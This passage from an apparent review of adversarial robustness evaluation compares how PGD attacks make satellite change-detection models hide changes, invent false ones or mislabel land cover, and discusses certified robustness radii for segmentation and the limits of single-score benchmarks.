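| Model | Fall in F-score | Hidden change | False change | Wrong meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRSCD4 | 88.9% | 32.0% | 28.7% | 98.9% |
| EGMSNet | 89.3% | 6.4% | 24.1% | 98.7% |
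| BGSNet | 91.4% | 3.5% | 47.1% | 97.8% |
| CPGNet | 94.8% | 17.6% | 33.6% | 98.9% |
| ChangeMamba | 91.6% | 5.5% | 36.9% | 98.1% |
| FoBa | 81.4% | 11.7% | 25.1% | 95.5% |

The attack lowered the F-scores of HRSCD4 and EGMSNet by almost the same percentage, but the share of previously detected changes that it hid was five times as large for HRSCD4. The mix of missed changes and false alarms also depends on the dataset. On JL1, a set of cropland images, HRSCD4 marked 67% of the unchanged land as changed and missed only 6% of the changes it had detected before the attack. FoBa marked 20% of the unchanged land as changed and missed 44% of the changes it had detected.

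The attack caused most of the land-cover errors. EGMSNet's F-scores on SECOND imply that, before the attack, between 15% and 29% of the changes it detected had the wrong land cover at one or both dates. The rate under attack is close to 100% partly because an error at either date makes the whole change count as wrong. At any one date, EGMSNet still gave the right land cover for about one in ten of these changes.

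Yu and colleagues warn against adding the three rates or reading them as shares of the total error, because they have different denominators. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pixels have changed and HRSCD4 detects 150 of them before the attack. At the rates in the table, the attack hides 48 changes, while 230 unchanged pixels appear as changed. There are almost five times as many false changes as hidden ones, although the two percentages are similar.

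### Two attacks with the same overall effect

Yu and colleagues also ran PGD with other losses. One of these concerns only the decision between "changed" and "unchanged". Against EGMSNet on SECOND, it lowered the overall score by about as much as the main attack did:

| Loss that the attack raises | Fall in overall F-score | Fall in F-score for locating change |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 89.3% | 14.2% |
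| Changed or unchanged | 91.1% | 86.9% |

The same pattern holds on average across all four datasets. The overall score fell by 89.6% and 88.6%, and the score for locating change fell by 23.1% and 85.6%.

The paper gives the three failure rates only for the main attack, but its other figures give a minimum for the number of changes the second attack hid. They imply that at least 16% of the pixels in SECOND had really changed. If EGMSNet had detected all of these and also reported all the unchanged land as changed, its F-score for locating change would have been at least 27%. Its F-score under the second attack was 9%, so it must have missed most of the real changes. By this calculation, the second attack hid at least half of the changes EGMSNet had detected before, while the main attack hid 6.4%.

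An agency that uses such a model to look for illegal construction should not treat 6.4% as the most an attacker could hide, because the main attack is rewarded for any wrong label in the final output.

### What budget causes a given loss

A tester can measure how large a perturbation must be to cause a given level of damage, instead of measuring the damage at a fixed budget. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, define a generalised robustness radius for this purpose, which is the size of the smallest perturbation that causes the chosen damage. The tester can choose any performance measure and any level of damage, such as a pixel accuracy below 50%.

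Nobody can compute the radius exactly in practice, so Massena and colleagues compute a lower bound. They build networks with a known Lipschitz constant L, which means that a perturbation of L2 norm ε can move the network's logits, taken over all pixels together, by at most L × ε. A correctly labelled pixel then has its own certified radius:

r = (logit of the true label − highest other logit) / (√2 · L)

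For example, if L is 1 and the true label leads by 0.42, an attacker has to lower the true label's logit by 0.21 and raise the other label's by 0.21, a change of length about 0.30. A pixel that the model already gets wrong has a radius of zero.

Different pixels have separate logits, so their radii combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle. Causing errors on n pixels takes a budget of at least

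√( r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ² )

where the sum covers the n pixels with the smallest radii. Suppose that an image has five pixels with radii of 0, 0.3, 0.4, 1.2 and 1.5:

| Wrong pixels | Pixel accuracy | Minimum budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.3 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 20% | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0% | 2.0 |

No perturbation smaller than 0.5 can push accuracy below 50%, so 0.5 is the certified lower bound on the perturbation size needed to do so. The table also shows how much damage an attacker can do with a given budget. With a budget of 1.0, an attacker can cause at most three errors, so accuracy stays at 40% or more. The model may be more robust than these bounds show, because the calculation assumes that the attacker can change each pixel's logits independently, which may not be possible with an actual change to the image.

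The paper's formula for pixel accuracy appears to be wrong. For an accuracy threshold γ, it uses the budget needed to get a share γ of the pixels wrong, but accuracy falls below γ as soon as more than 1 − γ are wrong. With a threshold of 80% in a five-pixel image, the formula would require four wrong pixels and certify a radius of 1.3. Two wrong pixels are enough to bring accuracy below 80%, and they may take a budget of only 0.3.

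The definition of the radius covers any measure, but Massena and colleagues derive certificates for only four:

- pixel accuracy
- the false negative rate, which is the share of an object's pixels that the model misses
- stability, which is the share of pixels that keep the label they had before the attack, whether or not it was right
- the intersection over union (IoU) of a single class, which is the number of pixels that the model correctly assigns to the class, divided by the number that either belong to it or receive its label

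They don't certify the mean IoU over all classes or a total cost. Certifying a total cost seems possible, but it would require a radius for each pair of pixel and wrong label, like the pairwise radius of Xin and colleagues, and a search for the set of errors with the highest total cost within the budget.

Certified robustness can differ greatly depending on the measure. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, Massena and colleagues certified a pixel accuracy of 81.8% at an L2 budget of 0.1. At the same budget, the certified IoU for the class "person" was 3.8%, down from 47.4% without an attack. People occupy few pixels, so high overall pixel accuracy doesn't rule out an attack that erases nearly all of them. The low certified IoU doesn't prove that such an attack exists.

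For a hospital, the false negative rate may matter most. On images of the bowel, Massena and colleagues certified that an attack budget of 0.3 can't raise the average share of missed polyp pixels above 87.1%. They also report that reaching 85% on an image takes a budget of at least 0.563 on average. Both figures can be true because a few very robust images can raise the average budget while most images fail at a much smaller one. A hospital would need the distribution of budgets, or at least the share of images whose budget falls below a given value.

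The certificates take about 0.1 seconds per Cityscapes image, roughly 1/600 of the time needed by a method based on randomized smoothing with a similar guarantee. But the budgets are tiny: an L2 budget of 0.1, spread evenly over a 1,024 by 1,024 colour image, changes each value by about a seventieth of a brightness step. An attack that changes every value by 2/255, the limit in the satellite study, would have an L2 norm of 13.9 on an image of this size.

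### What common benchmarks merge

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) presents two public benchmarks, one for segmentation models and one for object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it. The paper reports 6,139 evaluations of 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors. Some evaluations use attacks, and others use ordinary image faults such as blur and fog.

The main score is mean IoU over all classes for segmentation and mean average precision for detection. Mean average precision combines how many objects the model finds with how many of its detections are right. The reliability score is the lowest main score under any of several untargeted attacks. At a budget of 8/255, the attacks brought nearly all segmentation models close to zero, so their reliability scores barely differ.

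IoU can also give the same score to opposite failures, even though missing part of a pedestrian and braking for an empty road have different consequences for a car. Suppose an image contains 100 pedestrian pixels. If an attack hides 50 of them, the IoU for pedestrians is 50 / 100, or 50%. If it hides none but makes the model label 100 pixels of empty road as pedestrian, the IoU is 100 / 200, also 50%.

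The paper justifies relying on one score by showing that the usual measures correlate strongly across models. The ImageNet organisers gave a similar reason for dropping their hierarchical error, and it has the same weakness. Mean IoU and the two accuracy measures in the comparison each combine different failures into one number, so their agreement is little evidence of which failures occurred. For detectors, the comparison covers clean images and two kinds of image fault, but no attacks.

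In one example from the paper, blur and fog made a detector miss most objects in a photograph, while PGD made it report nonexistent objects in the same photograph. Mean average precision can fall in both cases, so a lower score doesn't show which error occurred. The benchmarks also score small, medium and large objects separately, but overall rates of missed objects and false detections would show developers this difference more clearly.

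### Who does the weighing

Separate failure rates are sometimes enough to compare two models without using error costs. On SECOND, EGMSNet had a lower rate than HRSCD4 for all three kinds of failure, although the attack lowered EGMSNet's F-score by a slightly larger percentage. However, a change that the attack hides no longer counts towards the wrong-meaning rate, so a model can lower that rate by missing more changes.

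EGMSNet and BGSNet are harder to compare because BGSNet lost fewer of the changes it had detected but reported false changes on almost twice as much unchanged land. In the earlier example of 1,000 pixels, with 200 real changes and 150 detected before the attack, BGSNet would have about 4.5 fewer hidden changes and 184 more false ones than EGMSNet. Ignoring wrong meanings, BGSNet's errors do less harm only if a hidden change is more than 41 times as bad as a false one. An agency looking for illegal building might accept that ratio, but one that must send an inspector to every reported change probably would not.

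The reader therefore still has to weigh the errors, but this is easier than filling in a cost matrix. SECOND has six kinds of land cover, which makes 30 possible changes plus "no change", so a full matrix would need 930 costs. Three failure types need only three weights, and a reader can try several sets of weights on the same results.

The drawback is that very different errors of the same type count equally. A hidden new building counts the same as a hidden patch of grass, and confusing two kinds of vegetation counts the same as confusing a building with water. Whoever defines the types decides which errors belong together, just as the designer of a label tree does. Publishing the full table of real and reported changes would let readers group the errors differently.
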